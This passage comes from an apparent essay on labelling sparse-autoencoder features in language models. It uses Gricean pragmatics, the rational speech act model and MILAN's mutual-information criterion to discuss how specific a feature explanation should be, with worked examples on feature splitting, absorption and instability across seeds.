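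The conclusion is too strong in another way, though. Dale and Reiter restricted their definition to phrases whose only purpose is to identify something. They set aside phrases such as "the newly painted table", which can both tell a guest where to sit and warn them not to lean on the table. People read an explanation of a unit to find out what the unit will do at least as much as to identify it, so judging the explanation purely as a distinguishing description would ignore most of its value.

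### An index, a pair of twins and a missing property

For a given model and set of SAEs, the description "layer 12, feature 4051" is true of exactly one unit, and anyone with the files can find that unit in seconds. The description meets all of Dale and Reiter's conditions, but it doesn't explain what the unit does, and a judge who had only this description would do no better than chance in a detection test.

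Some philosophers think proper names work the way a label like "feature 4051" does. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry *Reference* (2003), Ruth Barcan Marcus proposed that proper names are tags, with no linguistic meaning beyond the thing they refer to. On the causal theory that often accompanies this view, somebody names an object and other people pick up the name from them, without needing to know anything that sets the object apart. Kripke's example is the physicist Richard Feynman. Someone who has only overheard his name can still ask who Feynman is, and the question is about him. In the same way, someone can ask what feature 4051 does, and the question is worth asking because identifying the feature by its number doesn't explain what it does.

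It isn't necessary either. Suppose an SAE contains two features that always fire together at the same strength f, and whose decoder directions are both d. Their combined contribution to the rebuilt activity is

f·d + f·d = 2f·d

which is what a single feature firing twice as strongly would contribute. The standard training procedure doesn't prevent such twins, because the penalty depends on the total size of the activations, and that is the same for one feature at strength 6 as for two at strength 3. Someone who knew everything that activates these features, and everything they do to the model, would have a complete explanation of both. No description of their behaviour could tell them apart, and it would be absurd to mark the explanation down for that.

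Exact twins are probably rare, and near-twins need more care. If two features always fire together but have different decoder directions, switching one off can have a different effect from switching off the other. McCann suggests that some repetition may be part of how a model passes information along, with one concept represented in several layers. If so, a shared label is informative about the model. But a feature in an early layer can influence layers that a feature in a late layer can't, so their effects differ slightly, and adding the layer to the label is enough to separate them.

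In the last case, unit A from the invented model with four noun units fires on plural animate nouns in scientific text. The shortest description that singles it out is "animate nouns in scientific text", which misdescribes what A does because it omits the plural condition. Suppose a sample of scientific writing contains 100 animate nouns, 40 of them plural. A reader who relies on the short description expects A to fire on all 100. The description covers every noun that activates A, so its recall is 100%, but only 40 of its 100 predictions are right, so its precision is 40%.

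The word "plural" isn't needed to identify A, but it is essential for predicting when A activates. The Incremental Algorithm often keeps such properties, so it looks better for prediction than it did for finding short phrases. An ordinary detection test might not reveal that "plural" is missing from a description. If only two of the 100 random non-activating snippets contain a singular animate noun in scientific text, a perfect judge using the short description gets 198 of 200 answers right.

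### Who needs to find the unit

Identification matters most in searching, where a person starts from words and wants to find a unit. If someone looks up "plural nouns" in a directory and gets dozens of units with the same label, the label doesn't help them choose. The unit numbers don't help either, because the person doesn't yet know which number to look for.

Software that strengthens a unit or switches it off uses the unit's index, not its label. But the label still affects which unit a researcher chooses to edit and what they conclude from the result. Suppose five features promote plural verbs after plural nouns, and a researcher knows of only one. Switching it off may change very little, and the researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't rely on such features.

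In a circuit diagram, a unique number identifies each unit. But if an arrow leads from one unit labelled "plural nouns" to another with the same label, the reader can't tell what the second unit adds.

Surveys require the least specificity from feature labels. *Sparse Auto-Encoders and Holism about Large Language Models* includes a small survey of four features that are active on the word "growing" in a passage. One of them appears to fire on verbs that take a body part as an argument. The aim is to see whether such features capture the word's role in the passage, and a reader can follow the discussion without being able to find any of the features again. Very specific labels would even make it harder to get a rough count of the features in a layer that deal with grammar, because somebody would have to group the labels first.

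Ayonrinde and Jaburi criticise surveys that only catalogue a model's features, which they compare to naming every species of beetle in an ecosystem without learning how the species evolved or interact. The comparison also shows that surveys can have different standards. "Mostly beetles" may be an adequate summary of what lives under a log, but a catalogue of species is useless if a hundred of them have the same description.

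### As specific as the differences

A weaker requirement than the one in the original argument fits these cases better. An explanation should predict its unit's behaviour and distinguish the unit from its neighbours to the extent that their behaviour differs. It need not distinguish between units that behave identically.

If f and g behave alike on a text, an explanation that is wrong about one is also wrong about the other, so the two error rates can differ only because of texts on which exactly one unit fires. The margin e(g) − e(f), which measures how much better the explanation fits its own unit, f, therefore can't exceed d. The weaker requirement is that the margin should be close to d for each neighbour g.

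For exact twins, d is zero, so no description can have a margin above zero. An index gives the reader no predictions, so it has no margin beyond luck, however different the neighbours are. The short description of A gets the full margin against each of the other three units despite its mistakes, because they all concern singular nouns that activate neither A nor the other unit. Accuracy therefore has to remain a separate requirement. If we add a fifth unit that fires on singular animate nouns in scientific text, the description fits that unit better than it fits A, because of the 100 animate nouns in the sample, it is wrong about 40 for the new unit and 60 for A.

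Real labels vary in how specific they are. *SAEVerbalizer* (2026) compares two explanations of feature 14949. Neuronpedia's is "lasting, enduring, eternal states", while a newer method, which works from the feature's decoder direction, produced "forever". In the feature's top examples, the strongest token is consistently "forever". If the same SAE has another feature for "eternal", only the newer label distinguishes them. However, the top examples may be misleading, since weaker activations sometimes involve other words. For feature 115968, the two explanations are "Gu followed by letters or syllables" and "gu- prefix". These differ only in wording, so the weaker requirement gives no reason to prefer either.

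In McCann's hand-labelled collection, the annotators' notes contain some of the detail missing from the labels. The notes on various "plural nouns" features mention algebra, multiple languages, or a tendency to predict particular words such as "are" and "were". A score based only on the headline label doesn't reflect this detail.

Under the weaker requirement, a sentence about a unit can become inadequate when someone trains a larger SAE and new neighbours appear. The sentence is as true as before, but it is less useful for telling units apart, just as "the dog" stops being enough when a second dog enters the room. The choice of which units count as neighbours therefore matters, as does the way of measuring difference. Counting texts gives little weight to a rare input, even if it is the one a safety researcher cares about most, and it misses differences in effect. If two features fired on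 exactly the same plural nouns, d would be zero even if one promoted "are" and the other "were".

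## Which other units an explanation must rule out

In conversation, the scene determines the context set, but an explanation in a directory has no scene. Whoever writes or scores the explanation must choose the contrast set, and an explanation that singles out its unit from one set may not single it out from another.

An explanation could be required to rule out anything from every other unit in the model to just a few close neighbours of the target. McCann's proposed test uses the units whose activating texts overlap most with the target's. McCann notes that other choices, such as units with similar decoder directions, would give different scores. He guesses that they would rank explanations in roughly the same order, but hasn't checked.

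### Naming the layer

The widest contrast set is the whole model. In the Qwen model with more than five million features, naming the layer rules out all but about 80,000 of them, so the description of what the feature responds to only has to distinguish it from others in that layer. Similarly, a bakery customer who points at the lower shelf while asking for the round loaf only has to distinguish it from the other loaves on that shelf.

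Layer numbers are especially useful because neighbouring layers often contain near-copies of the same feature, which a description of the activating texts won't tell apart. Each layer of a language model reads from and adds to a running total called the residual stream, so the activity at one layer resembles the activity at the next. *Residual Stream Analysis with Multi-Layer SAEs* (2024) found that this resemblance is stronger in larger models. According to *Analyze Feature Flow to Enhance Interpretation and Steering in Language Models* (2025), most residual-stream features stay relatively unchanged across layers.

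Some of the evidence for near-copies is weaker than it looks. *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features* (Paulo and Belrose, 2025) reports that, according to DeepMind's interpretability team, every SAE in the team's public Gemma Scope collection started from the same random numbers. This shared starting point probably helped an earlier study find matching features in adjacent layers of Gemma 2.

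Naming the layer also helps more for some labels than for others. In the hand-labelled collection, 60 of the 106 labels that annotators used more than once span at least two layers. The 101 "plural nouns" features come from 18 sites, where a site is one component of one layer, so naming the site still leaves between five and six candidates on average. Naming the site doesn't help for the label "she", because all ten features with that label come from one site. The true numbers may be higher, since the annotators labelled only some of the features.

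One layer can also have several SAEs of different sizes, so a full address includes the SAE. But even a single dictionary of 16,384 features is an awkward contrast set, because most of the features are too easy to rule out. If five other features fire on nearly the same texts as the target, and the explanation fails to separate the target from any of them, it still rules out 99.97% of the dictionary. A score averaged over the whole dictionary would look almost perfect despite the five failures that could mislead a reader.

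### Finding the nearest neighbours

A smaller contrast set needs some measure of closeness, and there are three obvious ones.

The cheapest compares decoder directions. The cosine similarity of two directions is 1 if they are the same and 0 if they are at right angles:

cos(f, g) = (d_f · d_g) / (‖d_f‖ ‖d_g‖)

Computing the cosine between two features' decoder directions takes only the SAE's weights and no text. Features for related concepts tend to lie close together. Templeton and colleagues found features for San Francisco landmarks such as Alcatraz near each other, features for Lake Tahoe and Yosemite a little further away, and features for tourist attractions elsewhere, such as the Isle of Skye, further still. A decoder direction describes what a feature adds to the model's activity, not when it fires, but features with similar directions usually fire on similar text. *Sparse Autoencoders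 Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis* (Leask, Bussmann and colleagues, 2025) compared features from two GPT-2 SAEs. Among pairs with a cosine above 0.5, the cosine accounted for 87% of the variation in how similarly the features activated. *The Geometry of Concepts* (2024) found a weaker link in a model's earliest layer than in a later one.

The measure that McCann uses, Jaccard similarity, compares the activating texts directly:

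J(f, g) = (texts that activate both) / (texts that activate at least one)

If f fires on ten snippets and g on eight, and six of these are the same, then twelve snippets activate at least one of them and J is 6/12, or 0.5. The same calculation gave the score for "dog" against the pets neuron, with the word in place of the second unit. If u is the share of texts that activate at least one of the two units, then d, the share on which exactly one fires, is (1 − J)·u.

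Jaccard similarity depends on what counts as firing. *Evolution of SAE Features Across Layers in LLMs* (2024) counts a feature as active only when it reaches 20% of its own maximum, because the maximum varies widely between features. A more serious problem is that Jaccard similarity is low when one unit is much narrower than the other. Suppose one feature fires on 100 texts about dogs, and another fires on only the ten of those about poodles. Every text that activates the poodle feature also activates the dog feature, but their Jaccard similarity is only 0.1. The overlap coefficient, which *The Geometry of Concepts* also defines, divides the number of shared texts by the smaller feature's count, which gives 10/10, or 1. A list of the poodle feature's nearest neighbours by Jaccard similarity could easily leave out the dog feature, even though a vague explanation of the poodle feature, such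 as "dogs", fits the dog feature better.

The remaining measure is the similarity of the explanations. This suits a public directory, since a search returns features with similar explanations, but it inherits the explainer's mistakes. *SAEExplainer* (He, Zhao et al., 2026) gives the example of a Gemma feature that Neuronpedia explains as "coding syntax and elements related to web development or programming instructions". A text written to fit this explanation didn't activate the feature at all, while a text about the programming language Dart activated it strongly. Judged by its explanation, the feature would be compared with features for web development, although the ones it most needs to be distinguished from are probably features for other programming languages.

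The number of close neighbours depends heavily on the SAE. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* found that 71% of the top 100 features belonged to at least one redundant pair in the standard type of SAE, compared with under 4% in Matryoshka SAEs, which build smaller dictionaries into larger ones. An explainer could therefore be equally careful with both types and still produce far more ambiguous labels for the standard one.

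### Splitting and absorption

Many close neighbours come from feature splitting, in which larger dictionaries divide a concept more finely. Templeton and colleagues' SAE with one million features has a "San Francisco" feature. Their SAE with four million has two features in its place, and the one with 34 million has eleven. *A Geometric View for Understanding Concept Learning and Neuron Interpretation* (2026) describes the set of inputs that activate the broad unit as roughly the union of the sets that activate the narrow ones, with little overlap between those narrower sets. "San Francisco" may be enough to identify the feature in the first SAE, but each of the eleven features in the third needs a longer phrase.

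Larger dictionaries also combine concepts. Leask and colleagues illustrate this with a model that represents three colours and three shapes. A small SAE can use six features, one for each colour and shape, and a blue square activates two of them. A larger SAE can use nine, one for each combination, so only one is active at a time. The penalty on activations favours the nine-feature dictionary. This dictionary is harder to explain, because "blue" fits three of its features and so does "square".

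Splitting can be harmless. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, describe two features in one SAE for tokens that start with "L", one for the capital and the other for the lower-case letter. It is easy to write distinct explanations for these. They also describe a worse case, which they named feature absorption. It happens with nested concepts, where one concept (the child) occurs only when a broader one (the parent) does. The word "short" always starts with S, so "short" is a child of "starts with S". The "starts with S" feature should therefore fire on "short", but in one SAE it doesn't, and a feature for "short" fires instead.

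A small calculation shows why training produces this. Let w₁ and w₂ be perpendicular directions of length 1 that stand for "starts with S" and "short". On the word "short", the model's activity is w₁ + w₂. If each concept has its own feature, both features fire at strength 1, and the penalty is proportional to 1 + 1 = 2. If the second feature instead has the direction (w₁ + w₂)/√2, it can rebuild the same activity alone by firing at strength √2, about 1.41. The S feature then does not need to fire, and the penalty falls with no loss of accuracy.

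Chanin and colleagues confirmed that the "short" feature helps Gemma-2-2B identify the word's first letter. They asked the model for the first letter of "short" and switched off features one at a time. Switching off the "short" feature had by far the largest effect on the answer. That effect disappeared when they first removed the spelling component from the feature's direction. They found absorption in every SAE they tested, including hundreds that other researchers had released. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) reports average absorption rates of up to about 35%, rising as SAEs get larger and sparser. Newer training methods such as *C²R* (2026) reduce absorption.

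The accurate explanation of the S feature is something like "words starting with S, except 'short'", perhaps with a long list of further exceptions. *How Optimality Structures Sparse Dictionaries* (2026) describes absorption as ordinary splitting in which one of the categories is "not one of the others". The explanation has the same form as van Deemter's "black dog that is not a poodle", and an explainer can only find it with information about what is excluded, here the "short" feature. Jaccard similarity won't reveal that feature, because it never fires on the same token as the S feature and the token-level J is therefore zero. Decoder cosine works better in the calculation above, where it is 1/√2, or about 0.71. In the real SAE, though, the "short" feature compensates for a weak alignment with the spelling direction (a cosine of 0.12) by firing about five times as strongly as the S feature.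 Because the cosine is so low, a search by cosine could miss the feature too.

### Incoherent splitting in DECODE

*DECODE* (Kim, Lee, Hong and Jo) extends the idea of absorption to "incoherent splitting", in which two features divide a single concept without a clear conceptual boundary. For example, two features might each fire on an arbitrary half of mathematical vocabulary. Each would look fine alone, and the explanation "mathematical terms" might score well for both.

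The researchers built software to find such cases, and three interpretability experts used it on all 16,384 features of the Gemma SAE. The software set aside features that had no partner with a decoder cosine of at least 0.40, then showed the experts pairs of the remaining features, with the activating examples of one above those of the other. Each expert judged 59 to 79 pairs, and a simple classifier extended those judgements to the rest.

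In one pair, feature 13143 fired on words starting with "sta", such as "station", "static" and "Stanford", while feature 13256 fired only on "state". Each feature's explanation was faithful when read alone, and the second feature's was "references to 'state'". Only when the examples were side by side did an expert notice that the first feature seemed to cover every "sta" word except "state".

In the experts' results, 57, 18 and 42 features fall in this category, each less than 0.4% of the dictionary. These counts are probably too low. One of the researchers later labelled 233 of the features more slowly with help from Claude, and the experts' results included only 23% to 44% of the incoherent splits found among them. Still, even four times the highest count would be under 1.5% of the dictionary, so incoherent splitting looks uncommon in this SAE, at least among pairs with similar decoder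 directions.

An incoherent boundary can still be easy to describe. "Words starting with 'sta', except 'state'" separates the two features. But no short phrase would separate the arbitrary halves of mathematics. In that case the problem is in the SAE, and asking the explainer to be more specific can only produce a longer list of words.

Each measure of closeness misses some of these rivals, so a sensible contrast set would use more than one. It could include the features from the same layer and SAE with the closest decoder directions, and those whose activating texts overlap most. Overlap should be measured with the overlap coefficient so that broad parents count. A directory could add the features whose explanations read most alike. The list would still be short enough for a judge to work through.

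### After retraining

All this takes the dictionary as given, but a dictionary depends partly on the random numbers from which the SAE starts training, which a setting called the seed determines. Paulo and Belrose trained SAEs on the same data in the same order and changed only the seed. They paired the features of one SAE with those of another to maximize average similarity, and counted a feature as shared if its encoder and decoder directions each had a cosine similarity of at least 0.7 with its partner's. The SAEs shared 42% of their features on the small model Pythia 160M, but only 30% for a larger SAE on Llama 3 8B. Across nine seeds on Pythia, about 35% of an SAE's features appeared in none of the other eight.

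Some features that vanish in this way have excellent explanations. One feature's explanation, "Abbreviated country name in United States Supreme Court case citations", had a detection score of 0.865. The feature's partner in the second SAE had a cosine similarity of 0.10 to it and an explanation about characters embedded in longer words.

Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026) report somewhat more encouraging results in *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces*. They trained 96 SAEs on GPT-2 and found that a feature reappears in another run about 75% of the time on average. This isn't directly comparable with the figure for Llama, because they checked only decoder directions and used a smaller dictionary, and Paulo and Belrose had found that overlap shrinks as dictionaries grow. Most features recurred either in nearly every run or in almost none. Removing unstable features damaged the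 model's predictions less than removing a quarter as many stable ones. Explanations of unstable features were more often about surface details such as word fragments, and GPT-5 could tell stable from unstable features with 88% accuracy from the explanation alone.

Together, the unstable features occupy much the same region of the model's activity in every run, but each run divides the region differently. A precise description of one of these features is therefore useless for picking out a feature in another run, though a description of the whole region would still work.

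Leask and colleagues question more broadly whether any dictionary contains the right units. They call a set of units canonical if it is unique and complete and its units can't be divided further. When they compared GPT-2 SAEs with 768 and 1,536 features, 657 features in the larger SAE had no close counterpart in the smaller one, so the smaller one was incomplete. They then trained a second SAE on the decoder directions of a large SAE to see whether the large SAE's features were combinations of simpler parts. A feature for Albert Einstein split into parts for science, famous people, German and words starting with a capital E, among others.

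This is evidence against the idea that features are basic units, but it gives explainers a list of properties from which to build descriptions, which they currently lack. Leask and colleagues ran a small reference game using these properties. They gave GPT-4o-mini the explanations of a feature's parts and asked which of five features the parts belonged to. It chose correctly 73% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. However, the four distractors were random features, so the result doesn't show that the parts would distinguish Einstein from another German physicist.

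Researchers disagree about how to respond to this instability. Leask and colleagues recommend choosing whichever dictionary suits the task. *Position* (2025) argues that the field should prioritize consistency between runs, and Gerasimov and colleagues built more stable SAEs from features that recur, while reconstructing the model's activity just as accurately. A unique description is still useful to people who work with one particular SAE, such as those tracing circuits or monitoring a model. It identifies a part of that SAE, but the claim that the model itself contains such a part needs separate evidence. A good first check is whether the feature reappears under other seeds.

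### "Why this rather than that?"

Research on explanation also uses "contrast" in another sense. A question such as "Why did the company hire X?" usually has unspoken alternatives, which the philosopher Bas van Fraassen called its contrast class. *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability* (Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues, 2021) applied this idea to language models. It calls the event to be explained the fact and the alternative the foil. If the foil is that the company did not hire X, the explanation can leave out that X applied, because that is true either way. If the foil is that the company hired Y instead, it can also leave out a degree that both candidates have.

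One of their models reads a short biography and chooses an occupation. Its last layer has a direction w for each occupation. To find out why it chose "dentist" rather than "surgeon", they compute

u = w_dentist − w_surgeon

and keep only the part of the model's activity that lies along u. If the foil is "accountant" instead, u changes, and different words in the biography may turn out to matter.

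The alternatives that Jacovi and colleagues consider are outputs the model could have given for the same input, and the model gives only one of them. They explicitly leave aside why a particular neuron had a particular activation. The distractors for an explanation of a unit are other units, which all exist at once and may all fire on the same input.

Explaining what a model wrote and picking out one of its features can require different answers. "Its plural-noun features were active" may explain why a model wrote "are" rather than "is", but it doesn't pick out any one of those features. "Plural nouns in algebra" may pick out one of them without explaining anything the model wrote.

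## Informativeness in Grice, rational speech acts and mutual information

The contrast set determines which units a description has to rule out, but not how much detail to give or what readers will infer from that detail. Listeners infer a great deal from how much a speaker says, and some theories of how they do this are precise enough to apply numerically to the four invented noun units.

### What a needless detail suggests

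Grice (1975), in *Logic and Conversation*, imagines two people discussing a friend who works in a bank. One asks how the friend is getting on, and the other answers that he likes his colleagues and hasn't been to prison yet. The speaker hasn't called the friend dishonest, but the listener will look for a reason for the remark about prison and may infer that he could be. Grice calls this unstated message an implicature, and holds that listeners work it out by assuming the speaker is cooperating.

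Grice sorted what listeners expect from a cooperative speaker into four groups of maxims. Quantity means giving as much information as the exchange requires, and no more. Similarly, someone who needs four screws while mending a car expects to be handed four, rather than two or six. Quality means being truthful and having adequate evidence, Relation means being relevant, and Manner means being clear, brief and orderly.

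Dale and Reiter turned the maxims into rules for referring expressions. An expression should be accurate, contain enough to identify the object and no more, leave out properties that don't rule out any other object, and be short. If a room has only one table, "sit by the brown wooden table" identifies it as well as "sit by the table" does, but the hearer may wrongly conclude that the colour and the wood matter. Similarly, saying "look at the pit bull" when only one dog is around can suggest that the dog is dangerous.

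Explanations of units can mislead in the same way. A reader who sees "plural nouns in scientific text" may conclude that the feature ignores plural nouns elsewhere, or that another feature responds to those. If the explainer's snippets just happened to come from scientific papers, neither conclusion is justified. *SAEVerbalizer* describes a feature that its new method labels "lively atmosphere", though the feature's strongest token is consistently "lively", in texts about debates, music and places as well as atmospheres. The label "lively" would have been shorter, and it wouldn't have suggested that the feature is inactive in texts about lively debates.

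Leaving a detail out can also create an implicature. *Relevance Theory* (Wilson and Sperber, 2004) gives the example of someone who says they have written a third of a paper. Listeners take this to mean only a third, because a speaker who had written more would have said so. By the same reasoning, the explanation "plural nouns" suggests plural nouns of every kind.

That inference is only sound if the writer knew more and would have included it. Grice points out that the maxims can clash, as when a speaker can't give enough information without going beyond the evidence. An explainer given 40 snippets from one feature often faces this clash, so a reader should usually attribute a missing detail to a lack of evidence.

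Grice had doubts about the maxim against saying too much. He wrote that one could argue extra information merely wastes time, though it may also raise side issues or make hearers look for a point that isn't there. He also suspected that the maxim of relevance already covers this. And he thought people judge long-windedness more mildly than falsehood, which is a fair way to judge explanations too. The word "plural" isn't needed to single out unit A, but a reader who wants to predict when A fires has no reason to find it odd.

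### Detail for a purpose

Relevance theory, which Wilson and Sperber developed from Grice's work, replaces his list of maxims with a trade-off. A remark is more relevant when the hearer can draw more worthwhile conclusions from it, and less relevant when drawing them takes more effort. In their example, Mary, who dislikes most meat and is allergic to chicken, phones her host to ask about dinner. "We are serving chicken" is more relevant to her than "we are serving meat", because she can infer everything from it that she could from the vaguer answer, and also that the meal could trigger her allergy. It is also more relevant than "either we are serving chicken or 7² − 3 is not 46", which is logically equivalent but requires her to do arithmetic.

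An explainer can fail in both ways, with a label as vague as "meat" or with a long list of conditions that a few words would have covered. The theory compares answers without assigning them numbers, so it can't determine how many words a label should have. But it does count against giving several features the same label. Wilson and Sperber argue that a speaker who wants to be understood should choose words so that the first satisfactory interpretation is the intended one. Someone who searches a directory for one feature and finds eight with the same label has eight equally satisfactory interpretations.

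Van der Henst, Carles and Sperber (2002), in *Truthfulness and Relevance in Telling The Time*, tested whether people adjust their precision to the hearer's needs. They asked passers-by in France for the time and estimated how many rounded it to a multiple of five minutes. In a shopping centre, 94% of people with ordinary watches rounded, but only 49% did when the experimenter held up a watch and explained that it was going wrong. In a Paris park, the experimenter mentioned an appointment, and 97% of people rounded when it was at least 16 minutes away, compared with 75% when it was closer.

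In another of the experiments, 57% of people with digital watches rounded the time, although reading out the exact figure would have been easier, so laziness doesn't explain all the rounding. Rounding made the answer easier for hearers, usually with no disadvantage to them.

The standard explainer, like a passer-by asked for the time, doesn't know what the answer is for, so a short, rounded description is a sensible default. The appointment experiment suggests that rounding stops being sensible just before a meeting, when two minutes matter much more than they do half an hour earlier. Similarly, a small detail such as "in algebra" matters little if the nearest other feature fires on verbs, but a lot if it fires on plural nouns in geometry.

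The linguist Craige Roberts represents the purpose of an exchange as a question under discussion. In *Information structure in discourse* (Roberts, 2012), a question divides the possible states of the world into groups, one for each complete answer. A remark is relevant if it addresses the question, and people's practical goals largely determine which questions they take up. Three people might read the label "plural nouns" on unit A with different questions in mind:

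- Someone surveying the layer asks whether the unit deals with grammar, and the label answers this completely.
- Someone who has already found several plural-noun units asks which of them this one is, and the label gives no answer at all.
- Someone monitoring the model asks which texts will activate the unit. The label gives part of the answer and leaves out animacy and scientific text.

Roberts also describes how one question can contain another. Anyone who has fully answered "What do you like?" has also answered "What food do you like?" Similarly, a complete account of what every unit fires on would answer all three readers' questions, unless two units behaved identically, but it would take the surveyor years to read.

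### The rational speech act model

These theories explain why the right amount of detail varies, but leave the weighing to intuition. Frank and Goodman (2012), in *Predicting Pragmatic Reasoning in Language Games*, quantify part of it. Suppose a table holds a blue square, a blue circle and a green square, and someone asks for "the blue one". Both blue objects fit the words equally well, but a person who wanted the circle could have said "the circle", so the blue square is the better guess. Their theory, now known as the rational speech act model, reproduces this guess with an imaginary speaker and two imaginary listeners.

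The literal listener, L₀, takes words at face value. If a word w is true of |w| objects in the scene, this listener gives each of them the same probability:

L₀(r | w) = 1/|w| if w is true of object r, and 0 otherwise

The speaker, S, wants the literal listener to find the right object. The speaker usually, though not always, chooses the word that does this best:

S(w | r) ∝ exp(α · [log L₀(r | w) − cost(w)])

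The sign ∝ means that each value is divided by the total over all the available words, so the probabilities add up to 1. The number α is the speaker's rationality. When α is 0, the speaker chooses at random, and when it is very high, the speaker almost always chooses the best word. The cost can reflect a word's length or rarity.

Finally, the pragmatic listener, L₁, hears the word and reasons backwards to what the speaker probably meant:

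L₁(r | w) = S(w | r) · P(r) / Σ S(w | r′) · P(r′)

The sum is over all objects r′ in the scene. P(r) is the prior, the probability before anyone has spoken that a speaker would refer to r.

We can apply this model to the four noun units. A fires on plural animate nouns in scientific text, B on singular animate nouns in fiction, C on plural inanimate nouns in scientific text, and D on plural animate nouns in fiction. Suppose the speaker may use only one of the words "plural", "singular", "animate", "inanimate", "science" and "fiction". Every word has zero cost, all units are equally likely in advance, and α is 1. Since exp(log(1/|w|)) equals 1/|w|, the speaker chooses among the words that are true of a unit with probability proportional to 1/|w|, where |w| is the number of units the word applies to. Frank and Goodman (2012) call this preference for words that apply to fewer things the size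 principle in their supplementary materials.

"Plural" is true of A, C and D, so the literal listener who hears it gives A a probability of 1/3. The listener also gives A 1/3 after hearing "animate". "Science" is true only of A and C, so the listener who hears it gives A 1/2. For a speaker who means A, the three usable words have weights of 1/3, 1/3 and 1/2, which add up to 7/6. The speaker says "science" with probability (1/2)/(7/6), or 3/7.

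A speaker who means C has a better option. "Inanimate" is true of nothing else, so its weight is 1, while "science" has 1/2 and "plural" 1/3. These add up to 11/6, and the probability of "science" is only 3/11. The speaker's full set of choices is:

| Unit meant | plural | singular | animate | inanimate | science | fiction |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 0 | 3/7 | 0 |
| B | 0 | 6/11 | 2/11 | 0 | 0 | 3/11 |
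| C | 2/11 | 0 | 0 | 6/11 | 3/11 | 0 |
| D | 2/7 | 0 | 2/7 | 0 | 0 | 3/7 |

The pragmatic listener who hears "science" compares the 3/7 for A with the 3/11 for C, and gives A a probability of

(3/7) / (3/7 + 3/11) = 11/18

or about 0.61, up from the literal listener's 0.50. The word has become more informative although its meaning hasn't changed. The improvement depends on the speaker's rationality. If α is 4 instead of 1, the same calculation gives A about 0.92.

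It also depends on the prior. If readers come across C three times as often as A, the probability of A after "science" falls to 11/32, and C becomes the better guess. A rarely active feature may therefore need a more explicit label than a neighbour that is active more often.

Frank and Goodman tested the model on 745 people online. Each person saw three objects that differed in two respects, such as colour and shape, and divided 100 points among the possible answers. One group bet on which word a speaker would use for a given object. Another bet on which object a speaker meant by an unknown word, which measured the prior. A third group heard a real word and bet on the object. The model's predictions had a correlation of 0.98 with the first group's bets and 0.99 with the third's. Some of that fit comes from easy cases, since the listener correlation drops to 0.87 when predictions of 0 and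 100 are excluded. That is still a good fit for such a simple model, though choosing one word for one of three objects is a much simpler task than labelling thousands of features.

### When the speaker can't see the other objects

The pragmatic listener's gain from 0.50 to 0.61 comes entirely from an assumption about the speaker. Someone who meant C would have noticed that "science" also fits A, and would probably have said "inanimate". A standard explainer works on one unit at a time, so it can't notice such things. Suppose it chooses at random among the three words that are true of its unit. Then it says "science" for A with probability 1/3 and for C with probability 1/3, and the listener's calculation gives

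(1/3) / (1/3 + 1/3) = 1/2

which is the literal listener's answer. So readers who treat such an explainer's labels as carefully chosen will be more confident than they should be. The labels would support the stronger inference only if the explainer had compared the units.

Cost matters when phrases get longer. "Animate" and "science" together fit only A, which raises the literal listener's probability from 1/2 to 1 and the speaker's score by log 2, or about 0.69. The speaker will therefore prefer the pair to "science" alone if the cost of the extra word is less than 0.69. In the hand-labelled collection, 101 features are labelled "plural nouns". Adding enough detail to single out one of them would raise the score by log 101, or about 4.6, which would justify quite a long phrase.

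But adding "plural" to the pair gains nothing because the literal listener is already certain of the object, so the speaker leaves it out if the extra word carries any penalty. Like Dale and Reiter's definition, the basic model rewards a description only for identifying the object.

One can reward the speaker for something other than helping the listener find the right unit. Goodman and Frank's review, *Pragmatic Language Interpretation as Probabilistic Inference*, describes extensions in which the listener also reasons about the speaker's goals, which can account for hyperbole, irony and metaphor, among other things. For units, the goal could be to answer the reader's question. Suppose a reader only wants to know whether A responds to scientific text or fiction. "Science" settles this, so it scores 1. "Plural" scores 2/3, because two of the three units it fits respond to scientific text,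 and "animate" scores 1/3. The speaker now says "science" with probability 1/2 instead of 3/7, "plural" with probability 1/3, and "animate" with probability 1/6. "Plural" is twice as good as "animate" for this question, although they were equally good for finding A.

### MILAN and mutual information

*Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features* (Hernandez et al., 2022) introduced MILAN, a system for labelling neurons in vision models that already included a term for informativeness. The aim was to produce descriptions specific enough for cases like one neuron in the paper, which fires on grass near animals but not on grass without them.

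MILAN represents a neuron by the 15 images that activate it most, with the responsible regions marked. Call this set E. The system looks for the description d with the highest value of

log p(d | E) − log p(d)

Here p(d | E) is the probability that a person looking at E would write d, and p(d) is the probability that a person would write d for a neuron picked at random. The difference between their logarithms is the pointwise mutual information of d and E, which measures how much more often the two occur together than they would by chance. A caption such as "objects" might be likely for E, but people would write it for many other neurons too, so its score is low. A captioning network estimates p(d | E), and a small language model estimates p(d). Both learned from about 60,000 descriptions people wrote for 20,000 neurons.

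This turns out to be a listener's criterion. By Bayes' rule,

p(E | d) = p(d | E) · p(E) / p(d)

and taking logarithms and rearranging gives

log p(d | E) − log p(d) = log p(E | d) − log p(E)

For a given neuron, E is fixed, so log p(E) is the same for every description. The description that maximises the left side therefore also maximises p(E | d), the probability that a reader who has only the description would assign to this neuron. The pragmatic listener computes the same quantity, except that here the "speakers" are annotators describing neurons one by one. The other neurons affect this probability through p(d), the average of p(d | E′) over all neurons.

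In practice, the full criterion produced clumsy English. Subtracting log p(d) penalises common words, including "the" and other words that hold a sentence together. Hernandez and colleagues therefore gave the second term a weight of 0.2:

log p(d | E) − 0.2 · log p(d)

Apart from a constant, this equals 0.8 · log p(d | E) + 0.2 · log p(E | d). The first term measures how likely a person would be to write the description for the neuron, and the second, which has a quarter of the weight, measures how well a reader could identify the neuron from the description. MILAN also applies the score only to the 50 candidates left at the end of a search for probable captions, so an unusual but distinctive description may never be scored.

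The weight can change the outcome, as units A to D show. Suppose annotators write "plural" 60% of the time for any unit it fits, and "science" 40% of the time. "Plural" fits three of the four units, so its average probability is 0.45. "Science" fits two, so its average is 0.20. For A, the full criterion gives "plural" a score of 0.6/0.45, or 1.33, and "science" a score of 0.4/0.20, or 2, so it selects "science". With the weight of 0.2, the scores are 0.6/0.45^0.2, or 0.70, for "plural" and 0.4/0.20^0.2, or 0.55, for "science". MILAN would therefore choose "plural", which fits more units.

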